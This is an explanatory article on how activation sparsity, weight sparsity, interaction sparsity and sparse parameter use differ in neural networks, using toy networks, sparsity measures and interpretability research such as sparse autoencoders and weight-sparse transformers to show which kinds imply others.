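# How activation sparsity, weight sparsity and sparse interactions differ in neural networks

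## What are the four kinds of sparsity, and what is each a property of?

A collection of numbers is sparse when most of them are zero, or close enough to zero that dropping them changes little. Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience used the term long before large language models existed, usually for a description in which a few coefficients account for most of the signal. Engineers like sparse neural networks because a computer can skip arithmetic that involves a zero. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a trained network carries out, like them because a calculation with few parts is easier to follow.

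A network can be sparse in four ways, and it can have one kind of sparsity without another. With activation sparsity, most units are inactive on a given input. With weight sparsity, most weights are zero. With interaction sparsity, each part of the network affects only a few other parts. With sparse parameter use, each input needs only a small portion of the weights.

### A small network to count in

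A neural network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. On any given input, each unit has a number called its activation. To compute the activation of a unit in the next layer, the network multiplies each activation in the current layer by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input.

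Take a network with two inputs, four hidden units and two outputs:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₁ = h₁ + 2h₃
- y₂ = h₂ + 2h₄

The network has eight weights from the inputs to the hidden units and eight from the hidden units to the outputs. Six of these sixteen weights are zero, including the one from x₂ to h₁. For the input (3, 1), the hidden activations are (3, 1, 2, 0) and the outputs are (7, 1). For the input (1, 3), the hidden activations are (1, 3, 0, 2) and the outputs are (1, 7).

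### Features, superposition and circuits

Writing the hidden activations as (3, 1, 2, 0) means choosing a basis, which is the set of directions used to describe activations or weights. The individual neurons are the most obvious basis, but there are others. Sparsity depends on which one is used. For example, the vector (1, 1) has two nonzero entries, but if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (√2, 0), which has only one.

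Interpretability researchers would like a basis made of features. A feature is a direction or unit that represents one property of the input, such as a horizontal edge or a dog's head in a picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) starts from a hypothetical larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. It assumes that features are sparse because each occurs rarely, as a dog's head is absent from most positions in an image.

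Real networks have far fewer neurons than there are useful features. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. This overlap seldom does harm if the overlapping features seldom occur together, but it makes a single neuron respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that researchers train on a network's activations to separate overlapping features. It turns an activation vector a into a much longer vector f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinear function, and then rebuilds a as W_dec f + b_dec (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*). The entries of f are called latents. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt vector under a constraint that keeps most latents at zero. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives about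 32,000 latents as typical for a layer 1,000 units wide, and in its experiments, only the 32 largest are kept on each token (a word or piece of a word).

Ablation means replacing a unit, connection or parameter with zero or an average value to see what changes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses the average over the training text. A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on a chosen task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

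### The four definitions

Each formula below gives the share of things present, so a low number means a sparse network. Engineering papers often report the share of zeros instead.

**Activation sparsity** concerns the units on one input x:

A(x) = (units with a nonzero activation on x) / (all units)

In the small network, three of the four hidden units are active on the input (3, 1), so A is 75%. A is also 75% on (1, 3), but a different unit is inactive.

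**Weight sparsity** concerns the stored numbers, and no x appears in it:

W = (nonzero weights) / (all weights)

For the small network this is 10 of 16, or 62.5%.

**Interaction sparsity** concerns pairs. The pairs are ordered because influence runs from earlier units to later ones:

I = (ordered pairs in which changing one unit changes the other) / (all ordered pairs under study)

The value of I depends on whether it is measured at a single input or over all inputs. The small network has four pairs of an input variable and an output. Near (3, 1), the network computes y₁ = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and y₂ = x₂, so a small change to x₁ doesn't affect y₂, and I is 3 of 4. Near (1, 3), x₂ doesn't affect y₁, so I is again 3 of 4. Over all inputs, I is 4 of 4 because each input variable affects each output somewhere.

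Whether x₁ affects y₂ also depends on how much x₁ changes. Starting from (3, 1), lowering x₁ to 0 switches on h₄ and raises y₂ from 1 to 3. A popular way to measure interactions uses the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, evaluated at a single input point. The Jacobian reflects only the effect of small changes, so its entry for x₁ and y₂ would be zero at (3, 1).

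**Sparse parameter use** concerns the weights again, but on one input at a time:

U(x) = (fewest weights one can keep, with the rest set to zero, and still get the same output on x) / (all weights)

On the input (3, 1), unit h₄ is inactive, so we can remove its three nonzero weights along with the six weights that are already zero, leaving 7 of 16. On (1, 3), we can remove h₃ instead, which also leaves 7. Each of the ten nonzero weights is needed on at least one of the two inputs.

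The formula uses the smallest set of weights sufficient to produce the output, which can differ from the set of weights that matter individually. For the input (3, 1), the weight of −1 from x₁ to h₄ keeps h₄ at zero. Deleting that weight alone raises h₄ to 1 and y₂ to 3, but deleting all of h₄'s weights together leaves the output unchanged. Testing weights one at a time would have given 8 of 16.

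| Kind | What one counts | Does it vary with the input? | In which basis? | Small network at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | Units or features with a nonzero activation | Yes | Any basis for the activations: neurons, SAE latents | 3 of 4 |
| Weight sparsity | Nonzero entries of the weight matrices | No | The units at the two ends of each matrix | 10 of 16 |
| Interaction sparsity | Ordered pairs in which changing one changes the other | Yes at a single input; no when taken over all inputs | One basis for the causes and one for the effects | 3 of 4 for small changes |
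| Sparse parameter use | Weights needed to produce the output | Yes | Single weights, or larger pieces that add up to the weights | 7 of 16 |

*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, distinguishes model sparsity, whose pattern stays the same across inputs, from ephemeral sparsity, whose pattern depends on the input. Model sparsity includes weights that have been pruned (set permanently to zero), and ephemeral sparsity includes the zeros that ReLU produces.

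Mixture-of-experts models show why that division is not enough. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, call this "conditional sparsity". Gao and colleagues call the same architecture weight-dense, because almost all its weights are nonzero. Both descriptions are correct because W is close to 1 and U(x) is small by construction.

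Engineers also use a measure related to U(x). When a weight matrix multiplies a vector of activations, a zero activation makes a whole column of the matrix irrelevant, so the computer need not fetch that column from memory. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) uses the term "effective sparsity" for the share of a layer's weights that the model skips in this way while producing one token. The remaining weights are enough to approximate the output well, but fewer might also be enough, so they give an upper bound on U(x), to within whatever error one accepts.

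### Sparse on each input, sparse in each unit

People use "activation sparsity" to mean both that few units are active on each input and that each unit is active on few inputs. Suppose a layer has four units and receives four inputs. A(x) is 25% on every input if one unit is always active and the other three never are. It is also 25% on every input if each unit is active on a different single input. But in the first case the always-active unit is active on 100% of inputs, so it is not sparse at all, while in the second case every unit is active on only 25% of them.

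The average share of units active per input must equal the average share of inputs that activate each unit. If we write a 1 for each combination of unit and input where the unit is active, both averages are the number of 1s divided by sixteen, the total number of combinations. The average doesn't determine how the 1s are spread over the units.

Neuroscientists call the per-input property population sparseness and the per-unit property lifetime sparseness. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) recall that earlier experimental and modelling work treated the two as if they were interchangeable, until Willmore and Tolhurst insisted on the difference in 2001. It was an easy slip, because one formula serves for both. In the version by Vinje and Gallant that *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses, it reads

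S = (1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)) / (1 − 1/n)

where the n responses r are either those of all units to one stimulus or those of one unit to all stimuli. Zero means dense and one means sparse. For the layer with the always-on unit, population sparseness is 1 on every input, the maximum. The lifetime sparseness of that unit is 0, the minimum. (For the three dead units the formula divides zero by zero.)

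Besides population and lifetime sparsity, *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) lists "high dispersal", which means that all features should have about the same total activation. The always-on unit badly violates this condition. If activations are only 0 or 1, equal totals and sparsity on each input together imply that every unit is sparse over inputs, by the averaging argument above.

Without such a condition, a unit can be dense, and this happens in sparse autoencoders. The theory behind them assumes that each feature is rarely active, which is a claim about individual units. But a rule that keeps the 32 largest latents applies to each token separately, so the same latent can be kept on nearly every token. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and they note that in practice a substantial fraction of latents are active on 10% to 50%.

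Dense latents reflect something in the model's own activations rather than poor SAE training, at least in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Sun and colleagues zeroed the directions that the dense latents in that layer span, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Zeroing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have that effect. Some dense latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and there is no reason for such information to be rare.

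### Exact zeros, small values and peaked distributions

All four formulas test for zeros, but real networks often lack exact zeros. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) compared fifteen measures. The traditional one is L0, the number of nonzero entries. They reject it for most practical purposes because it treats a vanishingly small value exactly like a large one, so any noise ruins it. One fix is to count only entries above a threshold, but the result then depends on the threshold. Another is to measure how peaked the distribution is. Kurtosis does this by comparing fourth powers with squares, and for N values c it is N·Σc⁴ / (Σc²)². The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, is 0 when all entries are equal and approaches 1 when a single entry holds everything.

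| Activations | Nonzero (L0) | Above 0.1 | Kurtosis | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0 |

L0 puts the middle vector with the fully dense one. The other three measures put it with the sparse one.

Hurley and Rickard set six tests for a measure of sparsity, and of the fifteen measures only the Gini index passes them all. One test is that multiplying every value by the same constant should not change the measure. A thresholded count fails this test, which is a problem for networks. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU layer without biases by ten, and dividing all the weights out of it by ten, leaves the network's output unchanged. But the layer's activations become ten times larger, so some that were below the threshold no longer are.

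Kurtosis passes that test but has other problems. It fails another of the six tests, which requires sparsity to fall when part of a large entry is moved to a smaller one. Going from (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2) raises kurtosis slightly. More seriously, one large value can dominate the fourth powers, so (10, 1, 1, 1) scores 3.77, almost as high as (1, 0, 0, 0), though none of its entries is near zero. Kurtosis is also insensitive at the dense end. If entries are either on or off, it equals one divided by the share that is on, so it rises only from 1 to 2 when that share falls from 100% to 50%, but from 50 to 100 when the share falls from 2% to 1%. A rise in kurtosis is thus evidence of a more peaked distribution, but by itself gives little indication of how many entries one could drop.

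How sparse a current language model is depends on how sparsity is measured. If the model uses ReLU or squared ReLU, its zero activations can be counted directly. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that on average 92.7% of feed-forward activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with squared ReLU, and that the figure stayed above 91% in each of 256 test batches. Most recent models, however, use smoother functions such as SiLU or GELU. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these produce no exact zeros, so by L0 such a model is completely dense on every input. The alternative is to treat activations below a threshold as zero. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* sets a threshold for each weight matrix once, using about 20,000 tokens of text, and puts the reachable sparsity at 40%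 to 50% with little loss in accuracy.

The 93% and the 40% to 50% measure different things, so they don't show that one model is twice as sparse as the other. The 93% is the share of zeros. The 40% to 50% is how much can be removed before the output suffers, and it would change with how much loss one is willing to accept.

The same difficulty arises with the other kinds of sparsity. Gao and colleagues use kurtosis to measure the sparsity of the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its result), because its entries are rarely exactly zero. Farnik and colleagues count the entries of a Jacobian that exceed a threshold such as 0.01, because nothing in their method produces exact zeros between active latents. In a network with smooth activation functions, changing one unit would change almost every unit connected to it, at least slightly, and removing almost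 any nonzero weight would change the output. Any useful figure for interaction sparsity or sparse parameter use therefore depends on a tolerance, even if it is unstated.

### Who has drawn the distinction

Leo Gao, first author on the weight-sparse transformers work, plainly defines three kinds of sparsity in a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that every feature activates only occasionally, which is the per-unit reading. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features, which is interaction sparsity over all inputs. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero.

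Gao adds that weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity if the features are the neurons and residual channels (the single entries of the residual stream). In the small network, each zero weight is a missing direct connection between neighbouring layers, so the ten nonzero weights connect ten of the sixteen pairs. All four pairs of inputs and outputs, which are two steps apart, are connected. The condition on features matters because anyone who chooses different features has to count the connections again.

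If one sparse autoencoder is trained on the input of a feed-forward layer and another on its output, both sets of latents will be sparse on every token, but the map from one set to the other can still be dense. Farnik and colleagues also want each input latent to affect only a few output latents, and each output latent to depend on only a few input latents. They compare this to a Python function, which a person can reason about if it takes five arguments but not if it takes 32,000, however clear the meaning of each argument.

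A blog post by the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho, *Three faces of sparsity*, cuts the subject differently. Cho begins with sparse coding, in which one describes an observation x by a code z with few nonzero entries and a decoder turns z back into x. Cho names three properties:

- code sparsity: only a few entries of z are nonzero;
- computational sparsity: decoding takes only a few terms;
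- noise robustness: small random errors in the decoder's weights cause only a small error in x.

They coincide when the decoder is linear. In that case, x is a sum of columns of weights, each multiplied by one entry of z, so a column whose entry is zero requires no arithmetic and contributes no error. If z and x each have 1,000 entries and 10 entries of z are nonzero, decoding takes 10,000 multiplications instead of a million, and the errors of 10 columns add up instead of those of 1,000.

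If the decoder has a hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, the code can be sparse without the computation being sparse. The sparse code still cuts the first step to 10,000 multiplications, but its ten active entries can switch on hundreds of hidden units, and the second step generally needs its full million. The total falls only from two million to about one million. Cho suggests restoring computational sparsity by making the hidden layer sparse as well as the code.

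Code sparsity is activation sparsity at one layer. Computational sparsity is closest to sparse parameter use, since it concerns how many weights are used in the calculation for one observation. For noise robustness, Cho proposes a penalty on the Jacobian of the output with respect to the weights. Farnik and colleagues also penalise a Jacobian, but theirs contains derivatives with respect to activations.

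Outside such discussions, the word "sparse" on its own can mean any of these. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) gives a recipe for "Training Sparse LLMs" that uses ReLU and adds a penalty on the absolute size of the feed-forward activations. The recipe doesn't require any weights to be zero. Gao and colleagues also train sparse language models, but they mean "transformers where the vast majority of weights are zeros". In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and 1 activation in 4 is nonzero, so either 0.1% or 25% could be a fair answer to how sparse the models are.

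Efficiency research makes models sparse to save computation, whereas Gao and colleagues do it to get circuits that a person can read. They accept that their models are extremely inefficient to train and deploy, partly because scattered zeros save little time on ordinary hardware. Hoefler and colleagues explain in their survey that the position of every remaining weight has to be stored, and that chips built for dense arithmetic handle the irregular pattern badly. The survey also mentions work from the late 1980s that found pruned networks easier to interpret. Those networks had tens to hundreds of parameters, and in 2021 Hoefler and colleagues considered it an open question whether the benefit would carry over to models with millions or billions.

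## Does one kind of sparsity imply another?

The four kinds of sparsity give twelve possible implications, since each might imply any of the other three. Only one always holds. If most of a network's weights are zero, the network needs only a small share of its weights on any input. Five others hold only for certain layers, bases or inputs. The remaining six are false, and even very small networks provide counterexamples.

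### Implications that hold

If the weight from unit j to unit i in the next layer is zero, changing unit j cannot affect unit i through that matrix, whatever the other activations are. Gao and colleagues accordingly define an edge of a circuit as a nonzero entry in a weight matrix. Between two adjacent layers, the share of interacting pairs is at most the share of nonzero weights, so I ≤ W.

This assumes that nothing else mixes the units. Many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides an activation vector by its length. It turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 0) into (1, 0), so lowering the second input from 4 to 0 raises the first output from 0.6 to 1, even though no weight connects them.

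Weight sparsity implies sparse interactions. This follows from the definitions: the nonzero weights together always produce the network's output, so the smallest sufficient set can't be larger than the full set of nonzero weights, and U(x) ≤ W on every input.

A zero activation also makes the column of weights it multiplies irrelevant, but only for that input. If 5% of a layer's units are active, multiplying by the next matrix uses at most 5% of its columns. This saving applies only to that matrix. In Cho's decoder, the second matrix follows a dense hidden layer, so only the first matrix benefits.

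Activation sparsity also limits interactions on a single input. If k units are active in one layer and k in the next, at most k² pairs have both units active. With 32 active latents out of 32,000 on each side, that is 1,024 pairs out of about a billion, or one in a million. Farnik and colleagues rely on this bound to make their Jacobians small enough to compute. But all 1,024 pairs may interact, so interactions among the active latents can still be dense. The bound also applies to only one token, and a million tokens with suitably different groups of active latents would be enough for every one of the billion pairs to be active together at least once.

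The condition "active at both ends" matters because switching on an inactive unit can still have an effect. In the small network, for example, h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals 1 at the input (1, 0), and raising the inactive x₂ from 0 to 0.1 lowers h₃ to 0.9. Farnik and colleagues rule out such cases by differentiating a function that keeps only the k largest latents, so every latent that is off has a derivative of zero.

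Farnik and colleagues write that a sparse computational graph "necessarily implies a sparse Jacobian". If no path of nonzero weights leads from one unit to another, and no operation such as RMSNorm links them, the derivative of the second with respect to the first is zero at every input. The graph and the Jacobian must cover the same part of the network, though, because by the chain rule the Jacobian across several layers is the product of the single layers' Jacobians, and a product of sparse matrices can be dense.

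### Sparse layers, dense network

The Hadamard transform, a standard tool in signal processing, is a good example. It turns N numbers into N sums, and each sum contains all N numbers with plus or minus signs. For four numbers a, b, c and d, the outputs are:

- a + b + c + d
- a − b + c − d
- a + b − c − d
- a − b − c + d

A single matrix needs sixteen nonzero weights to make each of four outputs depend on all four inputs, a, b, c and d. Two layers can do it with only two nonzero weights per unit, so half the weights in each layer are zero. The first layer computes p = a + b, q = a − b, r = c + d and s = c − d. The second computes p + r, q + s, p − r and q − s.

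In the first layer, each unit combines its own position with one that is 1 place away. This distance doubles with each layer, reaching 512 places in the tenth. The number of inputs that each unit depends on also doubles, so ten layers are enough to cover 1,024 inputs. Each unit has two nonzero weights, which gives 20,480 across the ten layers out of about 10.5 million possible weights, so W is 0.2%. Every output depends on every input, so I is 100% from end to end.

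Mathematicians call this wiring pattern a butterfly. In *Efficient Identification of Butterfly Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021) prove that a matrix with a butterfly factorisation has essentially only one, apart from rescaling. They also give an algorithm that recovers the sparse layers from the dense product in about N² steps. So a network with a million nonzero weights and one with 20,480 can compute exactly the same function. They also cite the known result that any matrix is a product of butterfly-type layers if the number of layers can grow with N. With enough layers, a network with sparse weights in every layer can therefore compute any linear map, however dense its interactions.

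The pattern also has practical use. *Sparsity in neural networks can improve their privacy* (2023) notes that butterfly networks can classify images about as well as dense ones.

If each unit has at most d nonzero incoming weights, it depends on at most d^L of the units L layers earlier. Weight sparsity therefore limits interactions across L layers only when d^L is well below the width of the network. With ten weights per unit and a width of 1,000, a unit can depend on every unit three layers earlier.

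Dense layers can also combine into something sparse. Consider this network:

- h₁ = x₁ + x₂
- h₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y₁ = ½h₁ + ½h₂
- y₂ = ½h₁ − ½h₂

All eight weights are nonzero, but the second layer undoes the first, so y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. Only two of the four input-output pairs interact, so sparse end-to-end interactions don't imply sparse weights.

They don't imply sparse parameter use either. On the input (3, 1), the hidden activations are (4, 2) and the outputs are (3, 1). Every possible deletion of weights changes the outputs, so U is 8 of 8.

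The example also shows one way a dense graph can have a sparse Jacobian. Two paths connect x₁ to y₂, with strengths ½ and −½, and they cancel at every input. The derivative of y₂ with respect to x₁ is therefore zero everywhere, even though the connections exist. Ablating h₂ by setting it to zero stops the cancellation, and x₁ then affects both outputs.

### The same network in another basis

The first layer of that network is a change of basis, apart from a scale factor. A change of basis can add or remove zeros without changing what a network computes.

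The same linear map can have a dense matrix in one basis and a sparse matrix in another. For example, the matrix that maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂) has no zero entries. If we describe the same vectors by u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the map multiplies u by 3 and leaves v unchanged, so its matrix is diagonal and half its entries are zero. With 1,024 units, a diagonal matrix has at most 1,024 nonzero entries, but the same map can have more than a million in another basis.

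The residual stream of a transformer leaves a lot of freedom here. Write a block of the network as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), and choose an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning a rotation or a reflection. Then replace:

- x by Qx
- W_in by W_in Qᵀ
- W_out by Q W_out

Since Qᵀ undoes Q before the nonlinearity σ, the hidden units' activations don't change. The block's output is QF(x), the old output in the new basis. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this argument and notes that the change of basis can carry over from block to block. The argument works with RMSNorm, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. It fails with LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the entries and so treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from others.

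Randomly rotating the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer whose matrices are mostly zeros would therefore give a model with the same outputs and hardly any zero weights. I ≤ W would still hold in the new basis, but W would be so large that the bound would barely limit I.

The hidden layer can't be rotated as freely, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). In the coordinates u and v, (1, −1) is (0, √2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so converting back gives (1, −1). Rotating the hidden layer therefore changes what the network computes.

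Ning and Rangaraju (2025), in *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance*, avoid this problem by replacing ReLU. Their activation function splits the hidden vector into two parts and rescales each by a factor that depends only on the lengths of the two parts. Rotating either part before applying the function therefore gives the same result as rotating it afterward. They trained VGG-16, an image classifier, with this function, rotated each layer so that as much activation as possible fell on a few axes, and removed the units on the axes with the least activation.

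Ning and Rangaraju could remove roughly 30% of the parameters in the original basis before accuracy became unreliable. After the rotation, they could remove roughly 70% without any retraining. The rotation doesn't change the function, so the difference comes from the choice of basis. The drawback was that their unpruned network was 4.52% less accurate than a ReLU version.

*QuaRot* (2024) uses the same freedom for nearly the opposite purpose. It rotates language models to remove unusually large activations, so the models can run on 4-bit numbers.

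### Which weights each input uses

Suppose a 100 by 100 matrix with no zero entries receives inputs in which one unit is 1 and the other 99 are 0. The output is then a single column of the matrix, so each input uses 100 of the 10,000 weights (U = 1%). Each of the 100 possible inputs uses a different column, so together they use all the weights. Although only 1% of the input layer is active at a time, every weight is nonzero (W = 100%) and every input unit affects every output unit.

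Making the dense outputs in this example sparse need not make the weights or interactions sparse. Suppose the diagonal weights are 1, all the others are −1, and the outputs pass through a ReLU. When only unit 7 is on in the input, only unit 7 is on in the output. In both layers, 1% of the units are active on each input, and each unit is active on 1% of the inputs. But no weight is zero, and each input unit still affects every output. For example, raising x₃ while x₇ is on lowers output 7.

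A permutation matrix is the reverse case. It has a single 1 in each row and column, so it only reorders its inputs. A 100 by 100 permutation matrix has 100 nonzero weights out of 10,000, so W is 1%. Each input unit affects one output unit, so I is also 1%. But if all the inputs are positive, every unit in both layers is active on every input. So neither sparse weights nor sparse interactions imply sparse activations.

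U(x) is also 1% for the permutation matrix, and it can't be higher because U(x) ≤ W. But every input uses the same 100 weights, which are all of the nonzero ones. Sparse weights therefore don't imply sparse parameter use, if that means different inputs rely on different parts of the network.

Training may still link kinds of sparsity that don't logically imply each other. Gao and colleagues found that as they made the weights sparser, the residual stream also became sparser, although they didn't directly force it to.

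Sparse parameter use implies little about other kinds of sparsity. Suppose a network routes each input to one of eight experts, and each expert is a dense 100 by 100 matrix of positive weights. Each input uses 10,000 of the 80,000 expert weights, or one eighth, and none of the 80,000 is zero. On positive inputs, every unit of the chosen expert is active, and each of its inputs affects each of its outputs. So U can be small on every input while the weights, the activations inside the expert and the interactions are all dense. If every input used the same expert, one could permanently delete the other seven and get sparse weights, but routing is meant to send different inputs to different experts.

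Maxout networks, an older design, also combine dense activations with selective use of weights. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and outputs the largest. *Maxout Networks* (2013) describes the representation as "not sparse at all", even though the gradient that trains the weights is highly sparse. *From Maxout to Channel-Out* (2013) calls this selective use of weights "sparse pathway coding", because only the largest sum determines the output and only its weights are updated.

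A maxout unit with four sums outputs only the largest, but on some inputs it needs more than a quarter of its weights. If the sums are 5, 2, 1 and −3, setting the weights for the three smaller sums to zero makes those sums zero, and the output is still 5. But if the sums are −1, −2, −4 and −6, the same deletion changes the output from −1 to 0. The weights for the three smaller sums receive no gradient on this input, but they affect the output because they keep those sums below the largest one.

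### Zero derivatives

A unit with a threshold also has a zero derivative wherever its output is flat, even if the connection from its input has a nonzero weight. For example, ReLU(x − 10) has value 0 and derivative 0 at x = 1, but value 10 and derivative 1 at x = 20, with the same weight on x in both cases. The Jacobian entry for this connection is zero at x = 1, and it would still be zero if averaged over any number of inputs below 10.

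The output can be nonzero on the flat stretch. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. The paper proposes that if two inputs differ in one feature and give different outputs, an attribution method should assign some of the difference to that feature. Derivatives at a single point fail this test.

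Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to choose a baseline, average the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiply by the distance. For f between 0 and 2, the derivative is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is ½, and ½ × 2 gives the true change of 1. For ReLU(x − 10) between 1 and 20, the same procedure correctly gives 10. But between 1 and 9 it gives 0, so the baseline still has to be on the other side of the threshold from the input.

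Smooth functions have a milder version of the problem. An example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) corresponds to f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1, f rises by 0.993, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Counting only derivatives above 0.05 as interactions would therefore miss an input responsible for almost the whole output at x = 1.

Farnik and colleagues accept that a sparse Jacobian doesn't by itself imply a sparse computational graph. They justify using it by measuring how close to linear the functions they study are, and the results could differ in another network.

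### Silent units

In the small network, deleting one weight can switch on the silent unit h₄, while deleting all its weights changes nothing. The same is true of a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) at the input (1, 1), where the sum is −1 and the unit outputs 0. Deleting the weight of −2 raises the output to 1, but deleting both incoming weights leaves it at 0.

Under U(x), activation sparsity in a ReLU layer makes it possible to delete both the incoming and outgoing weights of each silent unit. If the unit has a positive bias, deleting the incoming weights means the outgoing weights must be deleted too, because the bias alone would switch the unit on.

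Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a stricter standard. They split a model's weight matrices into simpler pieces that add up to the originals, and ask which pieces the model needs on each input. A piece counts as unneeded only if removing it wholly or partly, in any combination with the other unneeded pieces, leaves the output unchanged. If two pieces cancel each other, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, both count as needed.

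This standard, applied to the individual weights of ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) at (1, 1), requires the weight of −2 to keep at least half its size. At −1 the sum is exactly 0, and any weaker weight switches the unit on. The weight of 1 on x₁ can shrink by any amount as long as the other weight stays at −2.

The answer changes if the two weights are treated as one piece. Scaling both by a factor m between 0 and 1 makes the sum −m, so the unit stays silent for every m, and the piece is unneeded even by the strict standard. The number of parameters an input uses therefore depends on how one divides the parameters into pieces, much as the number of active units depends on the basis for the activations.

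A network may leave parameters unused because units are silent but also, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, because weights are at right angles to the current activations. A unit with incoming weights (1, −1) receives 1 − 1 = 0 from the input (1, 1), although both inputs are active and both weights are nonzero. In the coordinates u and v from above, the input is (√2, 0) and the weights are (0, √2), so the nonzero weight multiplies a zero activation. Activations can thus look dense in the wrong basis even when parameter use is sparse.

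### The twelve implications

In the table, "adjacent layers" are two layers connected by a single weight matrix, written in the basis of the layers' own units. The conditions in the rows that start from interaction sparsity also assume that one checks all inputs and that every unit is active on some of them.

| From | To | Verdict | Condition or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | Weight sparsity | False | Inputs with one active unit into a dense 100 by 100 matrix: 1% active, no zero weight |
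| Activation sparsity | Interaction sparsity | Valid under a condition | On one input, at most k² pairs are active at both ends; over all inputs, the same dense matrix links all 10,000 pairs |
| Activation sparsity | Sparse parameter use | Valid under a condition | Holds for a matrix whose input layer is sparse; fails for Cho's second matrix, which comes after a dense hidden layer |
| Weight sparsity | Activation sparsity | False | Permutation matrix on positive inputs: 1% of weights nonzero, every unit active |
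| Weight sparsity | Interaction sparsity | Valid under a condition | Holds for adjacent layers with no normalisation between them; fails across the ten layers of the Hadamard transform |
| Weight sparsity | Sparse parameter use | Valid | U(x) ≤ W, though a permutation matrix uses the same weights on every input |
| Interaction sparsity | Activation sparsity | False | Permutation matrix on positive inputs: each unit affects one other, every unit active |
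| Interaction sparsity | Weight sparsity | Valid under a condition | Holds for adjacent layers; fails for two dense layers that undo each other |
| Interaction sparsity | Sparse parameter use | Valid under a condition | Holds for adjacent layers; fails for the same two dense layers, which need 8 of 8 weights at (3, 1) |
| Sparse parameter use | Activation sparsity | False | Eight dense experts: one eighth of the weights in use, every unit of the chosen expert active |
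| Sparse parameter use | Weight sparsity | False | Eight dense experts: no zero weight |
| Sparse parameter use | Interaction sparsity | False | Eight dense experts: every input affects every output |

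## What does sparse activation show about a network?

The claim that only 3% of a network's units are active can refer to the network's own neurons or to the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on its activations. If most neurons in an ordinary network, trained to predict text or label images, turn out to be silent on most inputs, that is a discovery about the network. The figure for a sparse autoencoder mostly reflects a setting of the tool, because its training rule forces most latents to zero.

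### Neurons that fall silent during training

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), Li, You and colleagues counted active neurons in the feed-forward layers of T5, a language model from Google, and ViT, an image classifier. Both models used ReLU, which turns negative inputs into exact zeros. Before training, about 50% of the activations in T5-Base were nonzero, because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often. After training, the average was 2.7%, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%.

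In the first layer of a trained T5, about 93.5% of neurons are active on fewer than 10% of tokens, and none is dead. The low average share of active neurons therefore doesn't come from a few always-on neurons among thousands of dead ones. Each input activates few of the neurons, and nearly every neuron is active on few inputs. Widening the layers lowers the share of active neurons further, although their number goes up.

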